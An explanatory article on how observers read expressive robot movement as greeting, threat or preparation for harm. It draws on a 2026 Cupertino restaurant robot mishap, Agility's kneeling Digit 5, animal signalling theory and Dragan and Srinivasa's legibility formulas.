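# Expressive robot movement and the appearance of preparing to do harm

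## What expressive robot movement is and how it can be taken for a threat

Expressive robot movement is movement meant, wholly or partly, to communicate something to an observer, such as a wave, a nod, a dance or a pause that signals uncertainty. Functional movement completes a physical task, such as carrying a tray. Most robots use the same motors for both, and those motors are often strong enough to hurt people. Someone who sees a robot raise its arm may therefore have to work out whether it is greeting a guest, reaching for a plate or about to hit somebody.

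### The dancing robot in Cupertino

In March 2026, a video spread of a humanoid robot dancing for diners a few weeks earlier at a Haidilao hot pot restaurant in Cupertino, California. KTVU's *Dancing robot won't stop routine at Cupertino hot pot restaurant* describes the two-minute clip. The robot waves its arms from side to side and kicks its legs while customers laugh and film, then gets too close to a table and starts slapping it, sending chopsticks and sauce flying. According to Ngo (2026), in *Dancing humanoid robot loses control, knocks over tableware*, one employee grabbed the robot from behind while looking for its control app. Two colleagues joined her, and all three had to keep ducking its sauce-covered hands. The robot kept marching in place in their grip until staff switched it off and it froze.

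Accounts of the cause conflict. According to Ngo, an employee told The Mercury News that someone had accidentally switched on a more vigorous dance mode. The employee said the damage amounted to a few spilled sauces. eWeek's *Dancing Robot Goes Haywire at California Restaurant, Sends Plates and Food Flying* quotes Haidilao's statement to NBC News that the robot "was not malfunctioning or out of control". The company said that the movements were preprogrammed and that the trouble arose because someone had brought the robot closer to a table than usual at a guest's request.

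Both accounts could be true, since a livelier routine presumably needs more room. But in one the mistake was a wrong choice in an app, and in the other it was where the robot was standing. Both also come from the restaurant's side, which had an obvious reason to play down a malfunction, and KTVU left open whether a software glitch played a part. Nothing in either account suggests that the robot was trying to hurt someone.

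Some people saw an attack anyway. Fox Business' *Restaurant robot goes haywire, sends tableware flying* described the robot "violently striking" a customer's food and its "sudden attack on the dining space". The woman who filmed the scene said the robot was too close to the table and did not seem to be slapping it on purpose.

### One arm for greeting, work and harm

An actuator is a part that turns a command into physical movement or force, such as a joint motor, gripper, brake or valve. The Cupertino robot (apparently an AgiBot X2, according to The American Bazaar) uses the actuators in its arms to make a heart shape with its hands, shake hands and give high-fives. It does not serve food, though an arm with a suitable gripper could also lift a plate.

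To give a high-five, a robot raises an open hand and swings it towards a person. A slap starts the same way and uses the same shoulder and elbow motors in much the same way. It differs in speed, aim and whether the person is holding up a hand to meet it. A hand that moves twice as fast carries four times the kinetic energy, so a harmless gesture can become harmful when the robot makes the same movement faster.

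The ability to move that lets a robot communicate also lets it do harm. A screen or a loudspeaker can greet a guest without any risk of knocking over a pot. Audiences seem to notice this connection. Min (2026), in *Dancing robot performance goes awry, sending plates and chopsticks flying*, remarked that skilled robot dancing often makes people think about what the same abilities would mean in combat.

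Safety-critical hardware means actuators that can injure people or disable a protection if they move wrongly, for instance by releasing a brake that holds up a load. Whether an arm belongs in this class depends partly on what is near it. The American Bazaar pointed out that the robot could have knocked over bowls of hot soup and caused serious burns. A swing that might touch nothing on an empty floor can scald someone when there is a pot of broth nearby, even if the arm misses everyone.

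### How far expression and function come apart

The two kinds of movement sound like separate boxes, and often they are not. Hu, Sivapurapu and colleagues (2025), in *ELEGNT*, built a desk lamp with a six-jointed arm at Apple and wrote both aims into one formula. The lamp should choose the trajectory τ (the whole sequence of states it passes through) that maximises

$$F(\tau) + \gamma E(\tau)$$

F is the functional utility. In the simplest version, it counts the time steps the lamp spends in its goal state, such as with its head over a book and its light on. E is the expressive utility, which adds up how well each state along the way conveys the robot's intention, attention, attitude or emotion. γ is the weight given to expression.

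Suppose the lamp turns its head towards the book before moving there, and this glance delays its arrival by three time steps. The delay reduces F by three units, so the lamp should glance only if γ times the gain in E is more than three. It goes straight to the book when γ = 0, but glances first when γ is high enough, and the resulting trajectory is both functional and expressive. The formula has no penalty for hitting someone, so a designer has to impose that limit separately.

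Designers have a reason to set γ above zero. Hu and colleagues showed 21 people videos of the lamp doing six tasks, each in an expressive and a purely functional version. People rated the expressive versions significantly higher, with the largest benefit in social tasks such as conversation. The study was small and participants only watched a lamp on video, so it is weak evidence about how people would feel next to a strong humanoid.

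Robot arms in workplaces often have no face, voice or display, but they move in plain view all day. Bector, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Anatomy of Uncertainty* that the trajectories such an arm follows to do its job therefore also signal its attention and intentions. They set out to make an arm show how sure it is of what it perceives. They express confidence through advancing, direct motion toward a target, and full commitment through strength and suddenness. A punch is also strong and sudden, so an arm that is only showing confidence about which cup to pick up could alarm the person whose hand is next to the cup.

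A robot could stay within existing safety limits and still look as if it were attacking. The international standard ISO 10218-2:2025 covers industrial robot applications, and its requirements for robots that work alongside people set limits on speed, separation distance and contact force. As Bector and colleagues note, such requirements do not specify how a robot should communicate its intent.

### What changes when AI chooses the movement

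Embodied AI is an AI system that senses and acts through a physical body such as a robot, drone or vehicle. The Cupertino robot may barely qualify, since the employee called it remote-controlled and the company called its movements preprogrammed. In *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, Google DeepMind's July 2026 announcement of its latest robot models, Parada (2026) wrote that most robots are still preprogrammed or teleoperated (steered by a person from a distance) for narrow, repetitive tasks.

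The newer approach is the vision-language-action model, an AI model that turns camera images and instructions into movement commands. As Kadam and Parsa (2026) describe in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, developers usually start with a model already trained on web images and text, then train it further on recordings of robots at work. Each time the robot queries the model, it sends the camera images, the instruction and its joint readings. The model returns an "action chunk", a short run of actions that the robot carries out before the next query. NVIDIA's GR00T N1, a model for humanoids, computes a chunk of 16 actions in about 64 milliseconds.

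Each action in the chunk is typically a target position for the gripper or for each joint. A wave and a blow have the same format, with no label to mark one as a greeting. These movements are also harder to check in advance than a preprogrammed dance. Somebody can run the dance in an empty room, measure how far the arms reach and keep the robot that far from the tables, although nobody seems to have enforced such a distance in Cupertino. A vision-language-action model generates movement as it goes, in response to what the robot's cameras pick up, so the robot may move differently than it did in rehearsal.

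Some AI-run robots work differently. Kadam and Parsa mention two general models that Google introduced in October and November 2026, Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, which control robot arms by writing and running code. The movements of these arms are just as hard to interpret from across the room.

### Four outcomes of a judgement

Preparation for harm is movement that serves as a step towards injuring someone, whether or not anyone is meant to see it. Someone watching a robot for such movement may correctly raise an alarm, correctly raise none, raise a false alarm, or miss real preparation for harm.

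| | The movement is leading to harm | The movement is not leading to harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Alarm** | Correct alarm | False alarm |
| **No alarm** | Miss | Correct pass |

The errors trade off. A jumpier judge will miss less and interrupt more dances, and a calmer one the reverse.

Bystanders usually have only the movement and the setting to judge by. Operators also know what they told the robot to do, and they may be able to stop it. A monitor is an automated system that watches a robot using measurements from its sensors and can raise an alarm, slow the robot or stop it. In Cupertino the bystanders mostly laughed and the operators intervened. Nothing on board halted the robot when its hands hit the table, or when three people were hanging on to it. The operators could not act quickly on their own judgement either. NBC's technology analyst Joanna Stern said that the robot should have a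 kill switch but that the servers did not seem to know how to operate it, The American Bazaar reported.

The employees seem to have been right to grab the robot if they feared that somebody might get hit or scalded, but they would have been wrong to think it was about to attack.

Even the milder verdict is hard to confirm. TechSpot reported no injuries, but one would expect that whether the employees prevented an injury or there was never going to be one.

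Automated assessments can also blur the distinction between causing harm and preparing to do it. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a catalogue of AI incidents with AI-generated labels. Its entry *Restaurant Service Robots Cause Disruption and Safety Concerns in Texas and California* cites the robot's "erratic and uncontrolled behavior" and says that the restaurant's statement does not negate the harm. That is defensible as a claim about broken dishes and risk, but it is not evidence about whether the robot was preparing to injure anyone.

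### Bayes' rule in odds form

How much should a suspicious movement change a judge's mind? Let H be the hypothesis that a movement is preparation for harm, and E the thing the judge has observed. Bayes' rule gives P(H | E) = P(E | H) P(H) / P(E), and the same holds for "not H". Dividing one equation by the other cancels P(E) and leaves

$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\text{not } H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not } H)}$$

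The posterior odds that harm is being prepared equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio. The prior odds reflect how common such preparation is, before the judge takes the observation into account. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the observation is if harm is being prepared than if it is not.

In an example with invented numbers, one raised arm in 1,000 is preparation for harm, so the prior odds are 1 to 999. A fast swing towards a person follows in 80% of those cases and in 4% of the harmless ones, so the likelihood ratio is 20. The posterior odds are 20 to 999, or a probability of about 2%. The swing makes harm about twenty times as likely, but the movement is still very probably a harmless gesture such as a high-five. If the prior odds were even, the same swing would raise the probability of harm to about 95%.

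The rule also explains why the crash in Cupertino was poor evidence of an attack. A robot would hit a table if it were attacking it or if it were performing a wide-armed dance within reach of it. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, and the flying chopsticks should barely change the odds of an attack. Those odds were already tiny if the company is right that the movements were preprogrammed, because somebody would have had to program an attack or deliberately use the dance to carry one out.

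Expressive robot movement raises three questions: how a signal differs from a threat, a preparation for harm or a meaningless movement; how well observers and monitors tell them apart in practice; and what people should allow robots to do with hardware that can injure. The answer to the third affects the other two. If robots may dance with powerful arms, fast swings become common among harmless movements, so seeing one is weaker evidence of coming harm. Banning such dancing would make a fast swing stronger evidence, but it would also remove some of the expression that people in the lamp study liked.

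## Signals, threats, preparations and by-products

A threat is itself a message, so a robot's movements can't be sorted into communicative ones and threatening ones. Somebody who shakes a fist at a driver is communicating hostility and wants the driver to see it. Somebody who has already decided to punch the driver is also hostile, but isn't trying to communicate and may prefer to keep the fist out of sight.

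### Four kinds of movement

Four terms cover most of what a worried onlooker might be seeing.

- A friendly signal is a movement meant to tell an observer something other than readiness to do harm, such as a greeting or a hesitation that shows doubt.
- A threat display is a signal that the sender is ready to do harm. A security robot that squares up to a trespasser would be making one.
- Preparation for harm, as before, is a step towards injuring someone.
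- A by-product carries no message and serves no attack, but observers may read it as either. It often has a job of its own, as when a walking robot swings its arms for balance.

The terms overlap, because the message of a movement is a separate matter from whether the movement is a step towards injuring somebody.

| | A step towards injury | Not a step towards injury |
|---|---|---|
| **Message of readiness to harm** | Threat display and preparation for harm at once | Threat display only, such as a bluff |
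| **Friendly message** | Friendly signal that hides preparation for harm, such as a handshake offered in order to grab | Friendly signal only |
| **No message** | Preparation for harm only | By-product |

A security robot that raises its arm at a trespasser but would never strike belongs in the right-hand column, along with a robot that waves. It may badly frighten the trespasser, but it isn't preparing to hit anyone. A robot that offers a handshake in order to grab someone belongs in the left-hand column, however pleasant it looks.

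A movement can also cause injury without being a preparation for it. The dance in Cupertino was a friendly signal, but the robot still sent chopsticks flying. Safety depends on whether a movement causes harm, and a friendly purpose doesn't rule that out.

These terms can apply even if the robot has no intentions of its own. The purpose may be that of the programmer who wrote the movement or the operator who triggered it, or it may be the objective that a planner or training process optimises. These purposes can conflict. For example, a programmer may write a high-five as a greeting, but if an operator starts it because someone's face is in the way, the movement becomes a step towards injury and is therefore preparation for harm.

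### Signals and cues

Biologists cannot ask an animal what it meant, so they define signals by how they evolved. *The Transition from Animal to Linguistic Communication* gives the theorist Scott-Phillips's definition of a signal as an act or structure that affects the behaviour of other organisms, that evolved because of those effects, and that works because the receivers' response also evolved. A push also makes another animal move, but it works by force and needs no evolved response. Similarly, a robot that shoves a worker aside changes the worker's behaviour without signalling.

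A cue is informative but evolved for reasons other than signalling, as *Honesty, reliability, and information content of floral signals* explains. The paper applies this distinction between cues and signals to flowers and their pollinators. *The Indexical Voice* contrasts information that an animal gives with information that it gives off. A loud voice, for instance, may give off information about health or strength.

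For robots, design and training take the place of evolution. A robot's movement is a signal if a person or a training process shaped it for its effect on observers. Apple's desk lamp glances at a book because the formula behind its movements rewards expression, so the glance is a signal. If another lamp made the same turn at the same moment only because it had to point its light there, the turn would be a cue, even though an onlooker could learn just as much from it.

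Preparing to do harm also produces cues, and observers can detect it only because reaching, aiming or striking begins with a visible step. By-products cause trouble because people mistake them for cues to something else, such as anger or fear.

The condition about receivers is harder for robots to meet. People have not evolved a response to humanoids, and few have had time to learn one. A designer can teach people a new code, as carmakers did with brake lights, or borrow a gesture that people already understand. Borrowing is quicker, but the gesture brings its other associations with it.

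### How the start of an attack becomes a display

An intention movement is the incomplete first step of an act. *Proposing a neural framework for the evolution of elaborate courtship displays* describes how gannets and cormorants sink into a low crouch as they prepare to take off. The crouch is a cue to other birds that a take-off is likely.

Ritualization is the process by which such a movement becomes a signal. *Gestural acquisition in great apes* uses the wolf's snarl as an example. An ancestral wolf drew back its lips to bite. Another wolf that noticed this could anticipate the bite, and probably benefited. Once wolves reacted to bared teeth as if a bite were coming, a wolf could benefit from baring its teeth just to get that reaction. Over many generations, the lip movement may have become the snarl.

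On this account, the cue came before the signal. Lehmann, Goldman and colleagues (2014) report in *From Cues to Signals* that, according to current theory, many signalling systems began this way. In their simulation, predators rapidly evolved to recognise cues from prey, but the cues were in the prey's appearance rather than its movement.

Two animals can also develop a shortened movement within their own lifetimes, as *The origin of great ape gestural forms* describes. One ape performs an act, α, and its partner responds with another, β. After enough repetitions, the partner starts β before α is complete. The first ape can then perform only the beginning of α and wait for β. For example, an infant at first grabs its mother's hair and pulls itself up. Later, it touches her lightly on the back, and she lowers her back so the infant can climb on.

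That example comes from *Thirty years of great ape gestures*, which also describes a youngster starting a game by hesitantly raising an arm, as if about to hit another ape over the head. Researchers disagree about how much of their gesturing apes learn. Byrne and colleagues argue that inherited ritualization is fundamental to ape gestures. On both accounts, a gesture can be a shortened version of a practical act.

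This explains why many threat displays resemble the start of an attack. They began that way, and they work because receivers already had good reason to back away. The young ape's raised arm has the same kind of origin, but it is an invitation to play. A movement that looks like an attack is therefore weak evidence of a threat, and even weaker evidence that a blow is coming.

### Exaggeration, repetition and the cobra

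Ritualization usually changes a movement as well as shortening it. The movement can become exaggerated, and it can settle into a constant form, which the zoologist Desmond Morris called "typical intensity" in a passage that *Studies of the Behavioral Sequences* quotes. An attack would vary more because the attacker has to adjust reach, angle and force to where the victim is standing, whereas a display only has to be recognisable.

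Repetition helps an observer for a similar reason. Swinging three times at empty air does little to help an animal land a blow, but it may do a good deal to get the animal noticed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three empty swings in a row occur in 30% of displays and 3% of real attacks. The likelihood ratio for an attack is then 0.1, so an observer who thought an attack and a display equally likely should put the probability of an attack at about 9% after seeing the three swings.

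These clues don't always show whether a movement is a signal or a preparation. *Motion*, a discussion of how animals use movement to inform and to conceal, takes the spitting cobra as its example. The cobra tends to raise the front of its body before it spits, but it doesn't always spit after raising it. An opponent may retreat at the sight either way. The raised posture might be a signal that lets the opponent withdraw, or it might be the position from which the cobra defends itself, and it is likely to be difficult to tell which. It could also be both, which would put the cobra in the top left of the table above.

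Tawny crazy ants are easier to classify, at least when they curl their abdomens at opponents without spraying formic acid. *Game theory in biology* reports a dispute over whether threat displays in general reveal what an animal intends to do. The dispute arises because an animal with little will to fight could bluff.

### Whether this carries over to robots

Robots didn't evolve, so the evolutionary reasons for a threat display to look like an attack, or for a friendly gesture to have grown out of one, don't apply to them. A designer who wants a robot to warn people off can use a red light, which people are unlikely to mistake for the start of a punch. MIT Technology Review reported in June 2025 that Digit, a humanoid made by the American company Agility Robotics, already had lights that showed its status and direction of travel.

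Expressive movements can also look like preparations to do harm because of mechanics, as with the high-five and the slap, or because of copying. A robot that learns to gesture from recordings of people will reproduce human gestures, including any that resemble the start of a blow. Pearl (2026) mentions in *New Humanoid Worker Bot Seems to Cower When It Encounters Humans* that robots from the Chinese company Unitree perform preprogrammed martial arts for audiences. Such a routine can contain a whole punch, whereas a wolf's snarl keeps only the opening of a bite. If the punch is for show and nobody is in its path, it is still a friendly signal.

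Copying also makes it harder to say whether a movement is a signal. For example, a vision-language-action model might learn to hand over cups from recordings of a person who nodded each time. The robot's nod is a signal if the developers kept it because customers like it, but a by-product if the model reproduces it only because it was in the data, even though the person in the recording meant something by it. A customer could not tell which it was by watching the robot.

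The clues that help identify signals in animals are not equally useful for robots. Constant form is nearly useless with a preprogrammed arm, because the arm can weld, wave or strike in exactly the same way every time. Repetition is also a weak clue, since factory robots repeat functional movements all day. A robot controlled by a vision-language-action model, on the other hand, may wave slightly differently each time.

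Stopping short is also ambiguous. An arm that halts before it reaches a person may have been making a display, or it may have been about to hit the person when a safety system ordered a protective stop to prevent injury.

Exaggeration seems to carry over better. A flourish takes time, as the lamp's glance does, and wouldn't help a robot that only had a task to finish. But a badly tuned controller can also produce wasted movement that expresses nothing.

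The distinction between signal and cue in biology also applies to robots, as does the warning that one movement can be both a message and a step towards harm. The typical look of an animal display is much less applicable.

### A wave, a knife and a crouching robot dog

When a robot raises its arm to wave, the movement is a friendly signal from the start if its controller chose it as a greeting, even while the arm is in a position to strike. An onlooker can tell it from a blow only later, when the arm moves from side to side and stays out of reach instead of speeding up towards somebody.

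When a vision-language-action model controls a robot, even someone with full access to the robot's software may have to wait to see the rest of a movement. The model plans only a short run of actions at a time, so the commands for the rest of the movement may not exist yet when the arm goes up. In that case, the instruction the robot received and its behaviour in similar scenes are better evidence than its stored commands.

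Suppose a robot is chopping onions when somebody behind it asks a question, and it turns to answer with the knife still in its hand. The turn is a friendly signal because it shows who has the robot's attention, while the sweep of the blade is a by-product. The person who asked may see the sweep as a threat display, since people sometimes threaten each other by pointing knives.

The turn could injure someone even if the robot is only being polite. If the tip of the knife is 80 centimetres from the axis of the turn and the robot makes a quarter turn in one second, the tip travels about 1.3 metres, at roughly walking pace. A person standing in that arc could get a serious cut. The robot could avoid this by putting the knife down first, or by turning only its head, which would convey the same attention while the blade stayed over the chopping board.

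A robot dog that lowers its body is harder to classify, because many different acts begin that way. Legs must bend to push off, so the robot may be crouching before a jump, as gannets crouch before taking flight. The crouch is preparation for harm if the robot is about to jump at a person to knock them down. If it is about to jump onto a box, the crouch is functional, and it counts as a by-product only if somebody takes it for a threat. A designer might also have copied the bow real dogs use to invite play, or wanted the robot to look submissive.

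The robot may simply be about to switch off. Legged robots need power to stay upright, so a robot dog has less far to fall if it lies down first. The crouch alone is weak evidence for any of these explanations. An observer would learn more from where the robot is facing, whether it stays down and whether anyone has just pressed a stop button.

### The humanoid that dropped to its knees

On September 15, 2026, Agility Robotics unveiled Digit 5, a humanoid for warehouses and factories. In a promotional video, a person comes round a corner and the robot sinks towards the floor. In *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*, Tangermann (2026) wrote that the robot "cowers in apparent fear and drops to its knees". Pearl thought the movement looked like "a display of deep respect for humanity", but acknowledged that it might not be one.

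Agility's press release, which Pearl quotes, states that the robot monitors for people and responds by avoiding them, stopping or "assuming a seated position". Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) gives the purpose as avoiding a collision. The company's explanation does not involve fear or respect. Agility's technology chief, Pras Velagapudi, told Ars Technica that the response depends on what sort of human presence the robot detects.

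A two-legged robot would sit rather than simply stop because it has to keep exerting force through its legs to stay up, and without power it will probably fall over. An industrial arm, by contrast, can stop safely when someone cuts its power. Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* recounts that an earlier Digit robot relied on a safety controller outside its body and fell when it lost contact with that controller. The company later added an onboard safety computer and a controlled stop, in which the robot comes to rest before its power is fully cut.

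Velagapudi told MIT Technology Review in 2025 that when a person comes too close, the robot has a set time to reach a safe state, and that it might drop what it is carrying and go down on all fours before switching off. He was talking about an earlier Digit, so applying his explanation to Digit 5 is an inference, but a fairly safe one because Digit 5 also balances on two legs.

The robot's weight makes the precaution easy to understand. Prather and Keller (2025), in *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*, warn that a humanoid of 60 kilograms or more could trap a toddler or an elderly person if it collapsed. Digit 5 weighs 129 kilograms and stands 1.81 metres tall, according to Фокин (2026), in *Андроид Agility Robotics присел при опасном сближении с людьми*, a report on a Russian science site. If we assume its centre of mass is about 90 centimetres above the floor when it stands,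 a fall releases around 1,100 joules. If the robot first lowers its centre of mass to half that height under control, a later fall releases half as much energy.

Falling robots can also look aggressive. According to an interview with the Institution of Mechanical Engineers about a Digit that fell at a demonstration in Chicago, a Digit that trips while its systems still work thrusts its arms towards the ground to catch itself. A person standing in front of it would see a large machine lunge with both arms out. The lunge is a by-product of the robot trying to catch itself, but it could still hurt someone.

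The kneeling is best classified as a by-product too. It serves safety, it is not a step towards an attack, and onlookers read an emotion into it. The mechanical reason is enough to explain the movement, and Velagapudi gave it more than a year before anyone wrote about this robot flinching. One could still object that Agility perhaps designed the robot to look meek, since it wants people to trust its robots and chose to show the movement in an advertisement. Digit 5's signals are the separate visual and sound alerts that warn people when it is about to move.

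The kneeling is still a useful cue, because a worker who sees the robot kneel as they approach can infer that it has probably detected someone. But a Digit 5 that stays on its feet has not necessarily failed to detect the worker, because it may respond by stopping or steering around them instead.

The movement could yet become a signal. In *Falling Robots*, Loke compares how dancers and engineers manage falls, and argues that changing how a robot falls can make the fall expressive as well as safe. Tangermann found the kneeling "oddly reassuring". If workers agree, and Agility responds by making future robots kneel earlier or lower than balance requires, the company will have ritualized a safety stop. Its first customers are due to get the robot in the first half of 2027.

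## How people infer a robot's goal from its movement

In 1944, the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a film of simple moving shapes, and viewers saw purposes in the movements. People interpret robots' movements in much the same way. When the desk lamp built by Hu and colleagues stretched towards a note that was out of reach, one participant said it "seemed to struggle", even though that version of the lamp made no expressive movements. Another found the purely functional lamp "kinda creepy as if it was intently staring", because it barely moved during a conversation.

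A robot's movement therefore looks purposeful without extra work from its designers. Getting people to see the right purpose is harder, particularly before the movement is over.

### Two inferences in opposite directions

Suppose a robot's hand reaches for one of two cups on a table. Legibility is how quickly and confidently an observer who doesn't know which cup the robot will take can infer this goal from the movement. An observer who already knows the goal expects the hand to follow a certain path, and predictability is how closely the movement matches that expectation.

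The roboticists Anca Dragan, Kenton Lee and Siddhartha Srinivasa formalised this distinction in 2013. *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) connects it to research on how people interpret each other. For example, you infer that someone wants coffee when you see them pouring coffee beans into a grinder, and you expect them to pour the beans if you already know they want coffee.

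The movement people expect from a robot can differ from the movement that makes its goal clearest. If a robot is reaching for one of two cups that stand close together, an observer who knew the goal would expect a straight reach, but for most of the way that reach fits both cups. A path that bends away from the wrong cup reveals the goal sooner, but the informed observer wouldn't expect the detour. Dragan and Srinivasa compare this to handwriting, since people write their diaries in their usual hand but take more care over something another person has to read.

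A robot's most predictable path is sometimes also its most legible. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis, 2026) gives the example of a corridor, where a robot that drives efficiently towards one end can't be on its way to the other.

A robot's high-five and slap can begin in the same way. If the robot makes the most efficient movement for a high-five, the person who asked for it will find the movement predictable, but someone who has just walked into the room may not be able to tell what it is until the hands meet.

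### The probability of each goal

Dragan and Srinivasa model an observer who expects the robot to be efficient. A cost C measures how inefficient a trajectory is, for example by its length. The observer doesn't rule out wasteful trajectories but considers them exponentially less probable as their cost rises, so that the probability of a trajectory ξ is proportional to exp(−C[ξ]). Combining this with Bayes' rule gives the probability that the robot is pursuing goal G, given its movement so far:

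$$P(G \mid \xi_{S\to Q}) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\frac{\exp\left(-C[\xi_{S\to Q}] - V_G(Q)\right)}{\exp\left(-V_G(S)\right)}\,P(G)$$

The symbols have the following meanings:

- S is the robot's starting position, Q is its current position, and ξ with the subscript S→Q is the path it has taken between them.
- C[ξ] for that path is the cost so far.
- V_G(Q) is the lowest cost at which the robot could still get from Q to the goal G.
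- V_G(S) is the lowest cost at which it could have got to G from the start.
- P(G) is the prior probability of the goal.
- Z is the sum of the rest of the right-hand side over every goal the observer considers, which makes the probabilities add up to 1.

The fraction compares the least effort needed to reach goal G from the start through the robot's current position with the least effort needed to reach it from the start by any route. G remains a good explanation if heading there this way would waste little effort, but the probability of G falls if the movement so far would be a large detour.

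Dragan and Srinivasa note that their account also covers gestures like waving if an outcome, such as a greeting, replaces the goal location.

Suppose a robot raises its arm in front of a visitor, who considers two possible goals, a greeting and a strike. The movement so far has a cost of 1.0. The lowest cost of completing it is 3.0 for the greeting and 4.0 for the strike. From the starting position, the lowest total cost would have been 3.8 for either goal.

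For the greeting, the total cost through the current position is 1.0 + 3.0 = 4.0, which is 0.2 more than the best possible. The fraction is therefore exp(−0.2), or about 0.819. For the strike, the total is 5.0, which is 1.2 more than the best possible, and exp(−1.2) is about 0.301. If the visitor thought the two goals equally likely beforehand, the probability of a greeting is now

$$\frac{0.819}{0.819 + 0.301} \approx 0.73$$

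The cost so far is the same for either goal, so it cancels out. The best total costs are also equal in this example, so only the remaining costs matter. The remaining cost is 1.0 higher for the strike (B) than for A, which makes the observed movement e (about 2.7) times less probable under B.

Equal priors are a strange assumption here because they imply that half of all raised arms are the start of a strike. If the prior for a strike is 0.001, the probability of a strike given the movement is about 0.0004.

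### Goals the observer never considers

The formula divides all the probability among the goals on the observer's list. If the visitor considers only "greeting" and not "strike", Z has a single term, and the probability of a greeting is 1 whatever the arm does.

Suppose the arm had instead taken a path with a cost of 3.0 so far and a remaining cost of 5.0 for the greeting but only 1.0 for the strike. This movement is a large detour for a greeting but almost perfectly efficient for a strike. The table gives the probability of a strike for three visitors.

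| Visitor | First movement | Second movement |
|---|---|---|
| Thinks greeting and strike equally likely beforehand | 0.27 | 0.98 |
| Gives a strike a prior of 0.001 | 0.0004 | 0.05 |
| Never considers a strike | 0 | 0 |

The second visitor still thinks a greeting is much more likely than a strike, but is now over a hundred times more worried than after the first movement. The third can't learn anything about a strike from watching, even if the arm is a few centimetres from someone's face. Adding more harmless goals to this visitor's list, such as reaching for a plate, would only add more wrong answers.

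An observer can make the opposite mistake by considering only hostile goals. The formula would then yield the hostile goal that best fits the movement, even if the robot were waving.

Which goal a robot's movement reveals matters in harmless encounters too. Goyal and colleagues had 45 people walk up and down a hallway, putting stickers on an easel at each end, while a wheeled robot came the other way. Some versions of the robot moved in a way that revealed their destination, and others revealed the side on which they would pass. People moved more smoothly when the robot signalled its passing side, and they found it more competent and less demanding to deal with. They didn't much need to know where it was going. Likewise, someone standing beside a robot arm may care less about which cup it will pick up than about whether it will hit them on the way.

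Goyal and colleagues also account for the observer's attention by dividing the costs in their version of the formula by a number λ, which is higher when the person is more distracted. In the example with equal priors, raising λ from 1 to 4 reduces the probability of a greeting from 0.73 to 0.56. In the limit, a completely distracted pedestrian thinks every goal equally likely, because their formula has no priors. That seems wrong for strikes, since somebody looking at a phone doesn't usually think there is an even chance of being hit. With priors included, a distracted observer would fall back on what they expected before the robot moved.

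In a second hallway study, also with 45 people, legible movement still helped distracted participants walk smoothly, but their ratings of the robot didn't consistently show the benefit. People may benefit from a robot's movement without being able to report that it helped.

### Giving credit for early certainty

A goal that becomes obvious only at the last moment is of little use to somebody who has to get out of the way. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore score a whole trajectory by the probability that an observer assigns to the true goal at each moment, with more weight on the earlier moments:

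$$\text{Legibility}[\xi] = \frac{\int P(G_R \mid \xi_{S\to\xi(t)})\, f(t)\, dt}{\int f(t)\, dt}$$

G_R is the robot's actual goal, ξ(t) is its position at time t, and f(t) is the weight. One choice is f(t) = T − t, where T is the duration of the movement, so the weight falls steadily to zero. The score lies between 0 and 1.

A rough example is a four-second greeting in which the observer's belief is measured at the start of each second, with weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1. If the observer's probability of a greeting goes 0.5, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0, the score is (2.0 + 2.7 + 1.8 + 1.0) / 10 = 0.75. If it goes 0.5, 0.5, 0.6, 1.0, the score is 0.57. Both observers end up certain that the robot is greeting them, but the second can't tell for the first half of the movement.

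The score, like the formula it comes from, depends on the list of goals. A wave could score nearly perfectly for being clearly distinct from a handshake and still look like a blow to someone who thought the robot might strike.

### Why legible movement is exaggerated

A robot can raise its legibility score by making the other goals less plausible, as well as by approaching its own. Moving away from the wrong cup makes the robot's route to that cup less efficient, so that cup becomes a less probable goal. In *Legible Shared Autonomy*, a 2026 study of robot arms that people help steer, the robot starts by moving slightly away from the direct path if that makes the goal clearer, then converges on the target.

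The closer together the goals are, the more the robot needs to exaggerate its movement. In some cases exaggeration doesn't help at all. When a robot reaches for the middle of three cups in a row, bending the reach to either side would suggest one of the other cups, so the direct path is the most legible.

Legible motion is more worrying around obstacles. In an example from Dragan and Srinivasa's *Generating Legible Motion*, the most legible path passes closer to an obstacle than an observer would expect, because that side is further from the wrong goal. If the obstacle were somebody's hand, the robot would make its goal clearer by giving that person less room. As with the lamp's formula, a designer would have to add a separate limit, in this case on how close the robot can come.

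A robot can also exaggerate its movement too much. In a simple scene with two goals, Dragan and Srinivasa found that a computer maximising the score would keep pushing the path outwards without limit, because each further detour makes the wrong goal a little less probable and so improves the score. At some point, a real observer would stop comparing the two goals and suspect that the robot was malfunctioning or had a different goal entirely.

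The mathematics goes wrong here because the list doesn't include "something else", just as the third visitor's list didn't include "strike". To address this, Dragan and Srinivasa cap the cost of the path by requiring C[ξ] ≤ β. They call the paths within this limit a trust region, because the model's assumptions about observers should hold there. A higher β permits more exaggeration. The cap keeps the robot away from movements for which the model is likely to be wrong, but it doesn't correct the model itself.

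If a robot with strong arms makes a wide, sweeping wave, the gesture is easier to distinguish from a reach for a plate, but it takes up more space and looks less like ordinary work. An observer who decides that the robot is neither waving nor reaching for a plate may start to wonder whether it is preparing to do harm.

### The 2013 experiment

Dragan and Srinivasa tested the idea on 320 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each person watched a video of a dot moving towards one of two targets. The video lasted 28 seconds, so differences in reaction time would matter little. Participants had to stop the video as soon as they felt confident about which target the dot was heading for, and then name the target. Correct answers scored more the earlier they came, and wrong answers scored zero.

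Each participant saw only one of seven versions of the movement, so that nobody could learn from the other versions. One version took the direct, most predictable path. The other six were increasingly exaggerated, with caps of 10, 20, 40, 80, 160 and 320. Dragan and Srinivasa had 297 results after removing incomplete responses and people who failed an attention check.

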